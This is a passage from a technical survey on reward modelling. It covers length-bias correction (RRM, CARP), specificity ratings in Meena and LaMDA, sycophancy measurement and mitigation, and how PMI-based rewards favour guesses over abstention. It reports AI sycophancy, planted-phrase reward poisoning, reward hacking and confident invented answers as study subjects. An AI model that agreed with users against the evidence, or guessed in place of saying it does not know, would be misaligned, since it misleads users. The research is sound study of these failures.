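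Accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came mainly from difficult conversation questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The reward models were also used to choose among 64 responses and to label pairs for DPO. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 questions, with and without a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers.

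| Reward model | Use | Win rate, length-corrected (%) | Win rate, uncorrected (%) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5 | 57.6 | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8 | 63.0 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5 | 41.1 | 2,416 |
| ODIN (removes length bias only) | DPO | 48.3 | 37.1 | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7 | 43.2 | 1,722 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5 | 43.3 | 1,723 |

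Responses became much shorter, so the reward model evidently did not learn the awkward rule above. But ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved 78% of RRM's length-corrected gain with DPO. Most of what RRM fixed there seems to have been length, and the ties added little.

A planted bias gives better evidence that RRM can remove a feature nobody has named. Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, then added the phrase at random to new responses. The ordinary reward model favoured responses with the phrase, and RRM favoured them less. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found RRM's added pairs effective. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* instead minimises the mutual information between the reward and a known attribute, such as length, format or sycophancy.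 This can be more precise, but somebody has to name the attribute first.

RRM has the same weakness as MIPO's reshuffled responses, because a reward model can usually identify a response to another prompt by its topic alone.

### Separating prompt-free from prompt-related reward

Mao and colleagues left the data alone and changed the order in which the reward model learns from it. They split the difference in reward between two responses into two parts:

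Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr_related(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr_free(y₁, y₂).

The prompt-free part depends only on the responses, and the prompt-related part is whatever remains. Many splits would satisfy this equation. Mao and colleagues require that the prompt-related part, taken alone, should say nothing about which response wins until the prompt is known. The prompt-free part is then the number c for which

the average over prompts of 1 / (1 + e^−[Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − c]) = 1/2.

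Raising c always lowers the left-hand side, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval, without training another model.

Suppose a long answer scores 3 points more than a short one after one prompt and 1 point more after another, equally likely prompt. Then c = 2, and the prompt-related parts are +1 and −1. After the second prompt, the prompt-related part therefore favours the short answer, although the long one still has the higher total. With more prompts, c can differ from the mean, because a single extreme prompt affects c less than it affects the mean. For differences of 1, 1 and 10, c is about 2.1 and the mean is 4.

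The average weights each prompt by how likely it is to have produced the two responses, which is a weakness in the definition. By Oyama and colleagues' figures, a typical prompt makes its response about 10⁴² times as likely, so exact weighting would put almost all the weight on the true prompt, and nearly the whole difference would count as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues report prompt-related parts that grow during training, so their estimates must give other prompts far more weight than exact weighting would.

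Training then prioritises pairs with a small prompt-free gap, which is the chosen response's prompt-free score minus the rejected response's. At each step, the method sorts a batch into two clusters by this gap and keeps a running average of the boundary between them. Pairs below the boundary are used to update the reward model, while pairs above it return to the pool, up to a limited number of times. If a reward model has started to give longer responses higher scores, pairs where people chose the shorter response have a negative gap and are used first. Pairs where people chose the longer response are delayed because training on them would strengthen the bias.

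Mao and colleagues first tried this on two artificial datasets with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In the first dataset, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. Prioritising raised the RewardBench average from 50.6%, about what guessing would give, to 55.8%. For the second, they copied some of the examples, reversed the choice in each copy and added an instruction to its prompt. For example, if people had chosen the longer response, the added instruction was to make the response "as short as possible", and the shorter one was marked as chosen.

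A reward model that used the prompt could learn from both versions without conflict. Ordinary training on this mixture scored 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training on the original examples alone. Prioritised training on the mixture scored 51.6%. Part of the recovery came from favouring the original examples, which were harder to learn, over the added ones. All these scores are close to chance, so the size of the differences between them is more informative than the scores themselves.

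The standard experiments used larger models and ordinary preference data, with three runs each. Mao and colleagues trained the reward models in the first two rows on 300,000 pairs from the collection Liu and colleagues had used. They trained the reward model in the other rows on a different public dataset.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Llama 3 8B (%) | 72 | 77 | 82 |
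| RewardBench, Mistral 7B (%) | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| Length-corrected win rate, best of 4 (%) | 33.2 | 35.3 | 38.5 |
| Length-corrected win rate, best of 32 (%) | 35.8 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| Length-corrected win rate, DPO (%) | 30.5 | 39.5 | 40.6 |

With the Llama model, accuracy on reasoning rose from 78% to 89%, so the benefit extended beyond style. After DPO, the lead over RRM was only about one point.

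Mao and colleagues use the split between the prompt-free and prompt-related parts of the reward only to decide what to train on next. They advise against the simpler option of using the prompt-related part alone as the reward, because a real reward may not be a sum of two such parts and their estimates of the parts may be inaccurate.

### When subtracting a baseline removes useful information

Adding the same amount to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so training on pairs never determines that amount. Subtracting it can be a mistake, even though it might look like noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this for the case where developers pool responses to many prompts and keep the best as training data. They had human helpfulness ratings, from 0 to 4, for four responses to each of 378 prompts, and they kept the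 30% of responses with the highest rewards.

Six reward models selected responses with an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then adjusted each score by subtracting the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the subtraction removed this difference from the scores.

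Their tests also suggest that reward models use the prompt to some extent. With the real prompts, the average reward for a prompt's responses correlated with their average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. Such an instruction is an unusual input, which may account for part of the drop.

### CARP: recovering the prompt from the response

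*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a direct measure of how well a response reflects its prompt. The first stage of its two-stage method, CARP, trains a decoder to work backwards from a response to its prompt.

1. Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with one response each and had three large language models write three more. The four responses share the prompt's subject but differ in style, which should teach the decoder to disregard style.
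2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, turns each response into a list of its 192 strongest features.
3. The decoder, a single linear formula, predicts the prompt's embedding from those features. The embedding comes from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B as it reads the prompt.
4. The squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings is the reconstruction error, s(x, y). A low error means that the response identifies its prompt well.

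This is another form of the reverse score from MMI reranking. If the true embedding is normally distributed around the prediction with fixed variance, the log-probability of the prompt given the response is a constant minus a multiple of the error. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in error is then proportional to the difference in PMI.

The second stage trains the reward model on preference pairs with the decoder frozen. It replaces the difference in reward between the chosen response c and the rejected response d with

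r(x, c) − r(x, d) + k [ s(x, c) − s(x, d) ].

The best fit under this formula is the ordinary reward minus k times the error, so it penalizes responses that reflect the prompt poorly. In training, a pair gets more weight when the chosen response has the lower error and less weight when it has the higher error.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, k was 64,000, so a difference in error of 0.0001 would shift the predicted log-odds by 6.4, enough to turn an even chance into near certainty. Differences of that size must be common, because about 7% of pairs exceeded 0.005, the limit above which Lu and colleagues switched the adjustment off. If the published figures are on the same scale, CARP works mostly by selecting examples, as the method of Mao and colleagues does. It would give almost no weight to most pairs whose chosen response has the higher error, and almost full weight to the others.

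### Traceable to the prompt, but not preferred

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs about everyday help, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o mini rewrote each chosen response, making half of them longer and half more sycophantic without changing the facts. The original had the lower error in 87.7% of cases. The figure was 79.3% for a decoder trained with only one response per prompt, and 83.3% when it was trained on four times as many prompts, so the varied responses did help. The decoder may also have partly detected GPT-4o mini's style, since that model wrote all the rewrites. A rewrite that changed neither length nor tone would have been a useful control.

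On the same 300 prompts, the response people chose had a lower error than the one they rejected in 48.7% of cases, which is no better than chance. Both responses were written for the same prompt, so either one will usually reveal what the question was, and people choose between them for other reasons, such as accuracy or clarity. A response can therefore be easy to trace to its prompt without being a good answer to it. Gao and colleagues found much the same with their reverse score in 2020.

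Lu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the error adds something the preference labels lack. That is reasonable, but the result undercuts their argument that CARP widens the reward gap between good and bad responses because chosen responses usually reflect the prompt better. In this test, chosen responses did not reflect the prompt better. A signal unrelated to preference can still help by correcting a bias in the labels. If people tend to choose padded or flattering responses, and the decoder gives these a higher error, subtracting the error reduces that bias in the reward.

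The RewardBench results, in percent, are consistent with this. Lu and colleagues trained all the reward models on the same 70,000 pairs.

| Reward model | 2B, all pairs | 9B, all pairs | 9B, difficult conversations | 9B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.46 | 83.22 | 63.37 | 82.88 |
| RRM | 75.51 | 85.93 | 67.98 | 91.40 |
| CARP | 74.54 | 86.83 | 68.86 | 89.87 |

CARP improved on ordinary training at both model sizes, although it did slightly worse on safety questions. It scored 0.9 points higher than RRM with the larger model and 1.0 lower with the smaller one. The CARP figures are for the best value of k, which favours it a little. RRM raised accuracy on reasoning by 8.5 points in these experiments but lowered it by 4.0 in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so results for a single category are not very reliable.

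When the reward models chose the best of eight responses, CARP raised the length-corrected win rate from 48.31% to 49.94%. The uncorrected rate stayed at 40.99%, and the average response became 56 characters shorter. The 1.63-point gain in the corrected rate is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The clearest improvement was on another set of rewrites, in the everyday-help category. Lu and colleagues had a language model lengthen a response, shorten it again, and write a long version that drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary reward model scored the longer version above the shorter one about three times in four, while CARP did so close to half the time. When the two long versions were compared, the ordinary model scored the on-topic one higher 50.0% of the time and CARP 64.2%. The ordinary model apparently did no better than chance at detecting mild irrelevance, and CARP still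 missed it in more than a third of cases. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the error can also favour responses that are on topic but false.

### Asking people whether a reply is specific

Developers can also ask people about specificity directly, as Google did for two early chatbots. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Meena, raters judged whether a reply made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to that conversation. For example, "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is a specific reply to "I love tennis", but "That's nice" is not, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. Replies that made no sense counted as not specific, which rules out the garbled text that can score highest under PMI.

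Adiwardana and colleagues showed why the second question was necessary by building a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, compared with 62% and 39% for DialoGPT. Human replies were specific only 69% of the time in fixed conversations and 75% in free ones, so a perfect score is not a reasonable goal. Raters also agreed less about specificity (66%) than about sense (76%).

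Adiwardana and colleagues trained several versions of Meena on next-token prediction alone, without using these ratings. The better a version predicted people's words, the more sensible and specific raters found it. To choose a reply, they drew 20 random samples and kept the most probable one, with no penalty for common replies. Beam search with the same model still gave dull results. When the model was asked why it likes the ocean, beam search returned one variation after another on "I don't like the ocean, I love it."

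Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, did train on such ratings. They added a third question, whether a reply was interesting, and collected labels on 6,400 conversations, with five raters per reply. The model learned to predict the labels as well as to write replies. It generated several candidates, discarded any it rated unsafe, and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

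Thoppilan and colleagues also used the predictions to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the original training data and trained the model further on those. The table gives the percentage of replies that new raters put in each category. The full LaMDA system also learned to look up facts.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, before training on ratings | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 |
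| 137B, before training on ratings | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 |
| 137B, trained on quality and safety ratings | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 |
| 2B, full LaMDA | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 |
| 137B, full LaMDA | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 |

Training on the ratings raised specificity by 27 points, while making the model almost 70 times larger raised it by only three. The gain from training was expected because the test used the same questions as the training labels, but sensibleness rose too. LaMDA's specificity score of 79% is higher than the 69% people scored on the same set of conversations in 2020, though the raters were different.

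Later work treated specificity as one of several qualities, and not always the most important. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) weighs it against whether a source supports the reply. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) measured specificity by asking users to mark replies that "could have been used in many different situations". Users found TextDavinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, more fluent, sensible and interesting than the original Davinci. But Davinci's replies were more specific, and users were about as willing to keep talking to it as to TextDavinci.

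Developers now mostly ask which of two responses is better overall, as in the datasets behind RRM and CARP, or give a language model a list of criteria and have it judge. One such list, in *IRPM* (2026), includes "Relevance & Focus", which covers whether a response directly addresses the user's core question and avoids unnecessary information. Google's raters answered a different question. If a user mentions a sore knee after running, a chatbot could reply "Rest it, and see a doctor if the pain continues." This reply is relevant and focused, but it would apply equally well to a sore ankle, elbow or shoulder.

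## Sycophancy: which part of the prompt the answer depends on

A reply can also be specific because it repeats what the user already believes. A PMI reward discourages stock praise, which suits any prompt, but it can encourage this kind of agreement.

### Splitting the prompt into a question and an opinion

If a prompt consists of a question q and the user's opinion o, the chain rule splits the PMI of a response into two parts:

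PMI(y; q, o) = PMI(y; q) + PMI(y; o | q).

The first part is log p(y|q) − log p(y), and the second is log p(y|q, o) − log p(y|q). Adding them cancels log p(y|q), so the rule holds for every response.

Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question whose correct answer is "no", and adds that they think the answer is "yes". The table uses invented probabilities, and p(y) is the average over all yes-or-no questions. The compliment can come before either answer, so its probability is separate from those of the answers.

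| Response | p(y) | With the question | With the question and opinion | PMI from the question | PMI from the opinion | Total PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| "No" (right) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.34 | −0.56 | −0.22 |
| "What a great question!" | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The question favours "no", but the opinion contributes enough to put "yes" ahead. The compliment gains almost nothing from either part.

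The baseline distribution determines which parts of the prompt count. Subtracting the prediction after an empty prompt rewards a response for depending on both the question and the opinion. Subtracting the prediction for the question alone, as *Context Steering* does with user profiles, rewards it only for depending on the opinion.

With this split, the guidance formula from *Context Steering* becomes

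log p(y|q) + γ PMI(y; o | q).

As before, γ = 1 is ordinary decoding and γ = 0 removes the opinion's effect. Negative values push the answer away from the opinion. These are the probabilities of the wrong answer, "yes", in the example.

| γ | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

At γ = 2, "yes" has a weight of 0.6²/0.3 = 1.2 and "no" has a weight of 0.4²/0.7 = 0.23, so the model says "yes" 84% of the time. At γ = −1, the weights are 0.3²/0.6 = 0.15 and 0.7²/0.4 = 1.23, and the chance of "yes" falls to 11%, below the 30% it would be if the user had not stated an opinion. This helps only because the user is wrong. If "yes" were the right answer, the same setting would cut the chance of a correct reply from 60% to 11%.

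### Decoding away from a leading question

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Mitigating Sycophancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, used a negative γ with models that answer questions about images. They had GPT-4 add misleading hints to questions from existing tests. "Is there a dog in the image?" became "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." Their method, leading query contrastive decoding, first has a language model rewrite the leading query x_l as a neutral one, x_n. The image model then reads both versions, and the method draws each token from

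softmax[ (1 + α) logit(y|x_n, v) − α logit(y|x_l, v) ],

where v is the image and a logit is a token's score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Logits equal log-probabilities plus a constant, so this is the formula above with γ = −α. Zhao and colleagues set α to 0.1 throughout and added the usual plausibility constraint.

The table gives accuracy in percent for five models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The first four columns of figures are for the hardest set of POPE questions, and the last four are for RealworldQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. "Ideal" means the method used the original neutral question instead of a rewritten one.

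| Model | Neutral | With hint | Method | Ideal | Neutral | With hint | Method | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2 | 49.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 52.1 | 10.7 | 48.4 | 52.6 |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 88.3 | 63.7 | 9.2 | 30.1 | 66.8 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8 | 59.0 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 59.1 | 40.8 | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6 | 70.9 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |
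| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 55.7 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 56.2 |

The hints greatly lowered accuracy, and the method recovered nearly all of the loss on POPE. More detailed instructions did not work as well, and further lowered CogVLM2's accuracy on the hardest POPE questions from 57.0% to 36.1%. The method recovered less on RealworldQA because the rewriting model often failed to produce a good neutral question, which lowered CogVLM2's accuracy by more than 36 points.

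Most of the benefit comes from rewriting the question, not from the contrast. In the invented example, removing the opinion lowers the probability of the wrong answer from 60% to 30%, and adding the contrast with α = 0.1 lowers it only to 27%. The real results look similar, with the ideal version beating the neutral question alone by 0.7 to 3.9 points on POPE and 0.4 to 3.1 on RealworldQA. Even these gains may come from the plausibility constraint, because the baseline used random sampling, which the constraint alone makes more accurate.

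A later version of the method adjusts α and the constraint to each query. On MME, a broader set of image questions, hints lowered accuracy from 63% to 16%, and the new version raised it to 82%. But it also raised accuracy on neutral questions from 63% to 80%. Zhao and colleagues explain that the two predictions are nearly the same for a neutral question, so the contrast can hardly account for those 17 points. Hints toward the right answer mostly left accuracy unchanged when the method was in use, apart from small drops. Running the model twice made it 20% to 37% slower.

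### When the user's statement is evidence

Contrasting a prompt with a neutral question requires a person or model to decide which words are only opinion. "It seems like there isn't" is an easy case. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder one from medicine. A user who explains how the body absorbs and clears a drug supplies evidence, but one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" applies pressure. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together and adds that the first blocks the enzyme that breaks down the second. A neutral rewrite, "Are these two medicines safe together?", would delete the fact that settles the question.

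Even a bare opinion can be evidence. In the yes-or-no example, the user's opinion multiplies the odds of "yes" by 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2. By Bayes' theorem, this is the right adjustment if users say "I think it's yes" 3.5 times as often when the answer is yes as when it is no. A gardener asking about a plant they have grown for years may be that reliable, while somebody repeating a rumour probably isn't. PMI(y; o | q) is 0.69 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish good reasoning from sycophancy.

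Some tests of sycophancy also blur the distinction. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) pushes models toward an answer with statements such as "I was taught that…" and "Recent surveys show that…". A model that can't look up the surveys has some reason to take the second statement seriously. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), every model agreed more often when the user named a particular wrong answer than under the original set of challenges. A named answer carries more information than a general doubt, so a reasonable listener might also respond to it more strongly.

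### Comparing opposite opinions

Another way to measure the effect of an opinion is to reverse it. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, append a sentence that nudges the model toward one answer, A, then replace it with a sentence that nudges it away. Their score is

S = log₁₀ [ (P(A | nudged toward A) + τ) / (P(A | nudged away from A) + τ) ],

where P is the share of prompts for which the model chooses A, and τ = 0.000001 prevents division by zero. Without τ, and for a single prompt, S is the difference between the two opinions' conditional PMIs with A, in base-10 logarithms. Anything that both sentences do, such as drawing attention to A, cancels out. The measure needs no neutral prompt, no correct answer and no judge.

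They tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three collections: Reddit posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, pairs of answers to compare, and contested debate questions. On the Reddit posts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's score means it condemned the writer about 3.3 times as often when nudged toward doing so. Scores also depended on the wording of the nudge. When comparing answers, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.83 with "Consider that it's certainly A" and its opposite, but only 0.02 with the question "Isn't it certainly A?" and its opposite.

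The largest scores are misleading. Mistral scored 5.97 when comparing answers, which was possible only because it never chose A when nudged away from it. With 500 prompts, the smallest share above zero is 0.002, which would limit S to about 2.7. When the share is zero, the score depends mainly on τ, and setting τ to 0.001 would have given Mistral 2.97. Such extreme values also inflate averages, including Mistral's 1.35 for this collection.

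Bhalla and Gligorić then tried two remedies on the debate questions. Telling models "Do not be sycophantic" was unreliable, because it increased Llama's agreement with the user and pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 toward disagreeing for its own sake. The other remedy was to show the model ten worked examples of considering what it would answer if the user had stated the opposite opinion, and if the user had stated none, before deciding. The model then writes out the comparison itself. At the highest level of certainty, this lowered Opus's score from 1.40 to 0.02 and Llama's from 0.56 to 0.06. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37, and Haiku scored −0.37, meaning it now tended to disagree with the user.

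A model that ignored everything its users said would also score zero, so they checked whether Claude Sonnet still responded to evidence. With the reasoning examples in place, the model changed its answers when the prompt contained facts for or against a claim. This is the right control, though it covers only one model and one collection.

### Separate rewards for resisting pressure and using evidence

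Mohsin and colleagues built this control into training. They require two things of a model:

- *Pressure independence*: with the question and evidence fixed, the distribution of responses is the same with or without pressure from the user.
- *Evidence responsiveness*: with the question and pressure fixed, the distribution changes when the evidence does.

The response should have zero conditional mutual information with the pressure and positive conditional mutual information with the evidence. A single PMI score for the whole prompt adds the two together.

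The dataset has 800 questions on mathematics, physics, politics and matters of opinion. Each comes with two passages of evidence for opposite conclusions, and with three levels of pressure from a claimed authority who always takes the same side. The model first answers each question with each passage and no pressure. Five rewards use these answers as reference points. A small network computes the rewards by classifying whether one text implies or contradicts another.

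| Reward | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | The response doesn't contradict the unpressured answer for the same evidence |
| Context fidelity | The unpressured answer implies the response |
| Position consistency | When the evidence opposes the user, the response takes the side of the evidence |
| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | The response hedges, or follows from the user's opinion |
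| Factual correctness | The same calculation as context fidelity, for mathematics and physics only |

After ordinary fine-tuning on the unpressured answers, they trained with GRPO on a weighted sum of these. The best evidence that it worked comes from SycophancyEval, an older test with prompts unlike those in training. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the trained models still went along with it 53% to 64% of the time, down from 69% to 80% before, a drop of about 16 points for each of the five models. On another test, ELEPHANT, the models validated users and answered indirectly less often, but were no better at challenging a false premise or a doubtful moral claim.

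On the paper's own test questions, the models had little room to improve. Before training, they kept their position under pressure 96.1% of the time on factual questions, which rose to 97.2% afterwards. On matters of opinion, the rate rose from 94.2% to 96.6%. Removing any one of the first four rewards mainly worsened the measure most like it, which shows that the rewards have different effects. However, some published figures look wrong, because two intermediate models have negative scores on a measure that is an average of probabilities, which can't be negative.

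Two features of the design could train the wrong behavior. First, the agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so it discourages agreement that the other rewards encourage. Second, when two passages reach opposite conclusions on a mathematics question, at least one is wrong, but the model is still rewarded for following it. The "factual correctness" term also rewards this, because it compares the response with the model's own earlier answer. The training might therefore make the model easier to mislead with a persuasive but false document.

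### Reward models and judges

Other researchers have tried to make the reward model itself insensitive to sycophancy. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) choose a feature that shouldn't affect the reward and penalise any difference between the rewards of responses with and without it. They measure this difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions of rewards instead of just their averages.

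In the sycophancy test, users asked a question and suggested an answer. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." in front of the chosen response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. They then trained a model on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%, or to 19.78% when they applied it separately to chosen and rejected responses. The separate version probably did better because the phrase usually accompanied the better response in this data, so forcing equal rewards overall would also stop the reward model from recognising good answers.

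The improvement is less impressive than it looks. A model with an independent 97% chance of writing the phrase in each response would write it 50 times in a row for only 22% of prompts. The suggested answer was also correct in every prompt, so "Yes, you are right" was true.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which doesn't need anyone to name the feature it should ignore. CausalRM splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the reward from only one. Training also removes from the other part anything that predicts people's choices, so that part should end up holding irrelevant features. To test this, Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then added it at random to the test responses. Accuracy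 fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 for CausalRM. The theory doesn't fully explain this success, because the phrase does predict people's choices in the altered training data and so would seem to belong in the part that sets the reward.

Both experiments concern stock phrases, the kind of sycophancy that PMI already scores low. Neither tests whether a response agrees with an opinion, which depends on the prompt as well as the response. CARP's rewrite test doesn't either, because it pooled rewrites that were more sycophantic with others that were only longer.

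Agreement is often right, so extending the penalty to agreement itself would also penalize correct responses. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They used a language model to grade responses in three human preference datasets on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

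| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

People generally preferred agreement more when the user was right. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that the grader considered invalid. A reward model trained on such votes could learn real sycophancy, but one that ignored agreement would lose a preference that is often justified.

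Replacing people with a language-model judge can add its own pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the instructions for social harmony, the judge was to favour responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to cause trouble, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on instructions that favoured the value, and again on instructions that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with training towards the value and 36.9% with training towards its opposite, and it was higher with training towards the value for all 20. For 20 values chosen at random, it was higher for some and lower for others.

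### Whether personalisation is harmless

MIPO improved personalisation by making responses depend more on a description of the user. This can be harmful, because several recent studies have found that such descriptions affect whether a model corrects its user, not only its tone and emphasis.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for 953 invented users, each message containing a claim that a model might wrongly accept. They gave the messages to 14 models, with different material placed before each message. The table shows the change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with the message alone. The long conversations had 32,000 tokens.

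| Material before the message | Change |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation in keeping with it | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics | −1.45 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |

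The user's own profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The last two rows are controls, which show that neither the length of the prompt nor the mere presence of a profile explains the increase. Personal conversations had an effect even when they came from a different user. The profiles and messages are synthetic, and the messages invite sycophancy, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in practice.

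A reward for depending on the profile would amplify this effect. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement from about 22% to about 29% on average. If a single model had these rates and we treat all agreeing answers as one response, guidance at γ = 2 would raise the rate to about 37%. A model like GPT-4o Mini would presumably do much worse.

The choice of contrast may matter. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined queries on which personalisation made models sycophantic. For 57.8% of these queries, at least three quarters of the user profiles had this effect, and for only 5.5%, a quarter of the profiles or fewer did. This suggests that having any profile matters more than whose it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' result for other users' profiles suggests the opposite, perhaps because they wrote each message for one particular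 user, which made other profiles irrelevant to it.

If most profiles do trigger the same agreement, whether MIPO reinforces it would depend on which of the two main kinds of rejected response is used. When the rejected response uses another user's preferences, both responses contain the agreement, so it largely cancels out. When the rejected response uses no preferences, only the chosen response contains the agreement, so training reinforces it. This second kind of rejected response also usually gave the larger personalisation gains.

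Products usually build profiles automatically from past conversations, and this step can make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models and found more sycophancy than when the models read the earlier conversations directly. Extracting the memories accounted for much of the increase, possibly because a short note such as "believes the supplement works" keeps the user's opinion but loses the discussion around it.

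The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in general, but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model writes poor profiles. Information about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either. The same study notes that a model can adapt advice to how a user sees themselves and still offer constructive criticism.

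Sometimes a model needs to depend on its memory to avoid sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions in which users falsely claim to have told the model something earlier. A model can correct these users only if it checks its stored memories, so training it to ignore everything it knows about the user would make it more likely to accept the false claim.

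## Evasion, refusal and invented detail

Sometimes the honest reply to a question would also suit thousands of other questions. If a user asks when a small village opened its first library and the model has no record of it, "I don't know" is the right answer, but PMI gives a guessed year a higher score because it is more specific to the question.

### Abstaining, guessing and being right

Suppose the library opened in 1907. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.40 and spreads the other 0.60 evenly over thirty plausible years, including 1907.

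| Reply | Probability with the question | Probability over all prompts | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.61 |
| "In 1907" (true) | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 6.91 |
| "In 1911" (false) | 0.02 | 0.00002 | 6.91 |

The two years have the same PMI because the model has no information that distinguishes them. PMI compares two of the model's own probabilities, and neither depends on when the library opened. The false year would even score higher, with a PMI of 7.60, if "In 1911" were half as common over all prompts. The abstention can't score as high as either year, because a reply with an overall probability of 0.08 has a maximum PMI of 2.53.

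Applying the guidance formula for whole responses at γ = 1.5 cuts abstentions from 40% of replies to 4.5%. True answers rise from 2% to 3.2%, which would count as an improvement on a test that scores only correct answers, but false answers rise from 58% to 92.3%.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a score that would detect the problem. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and an abstention earns 0. A model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − 4(1 − p) if it answers, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 0.8. On this scale the library replies average −2.30 points before guidance and −3.66 after it, while a model that always abstained would score 0.

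### Three reasons for not answering

A model can use the same stock phrase to evade a question it could answer, to indicate that it lacks the answer, or to decline a harmful request, so counting stock phrases doesn't distinguish these cases.

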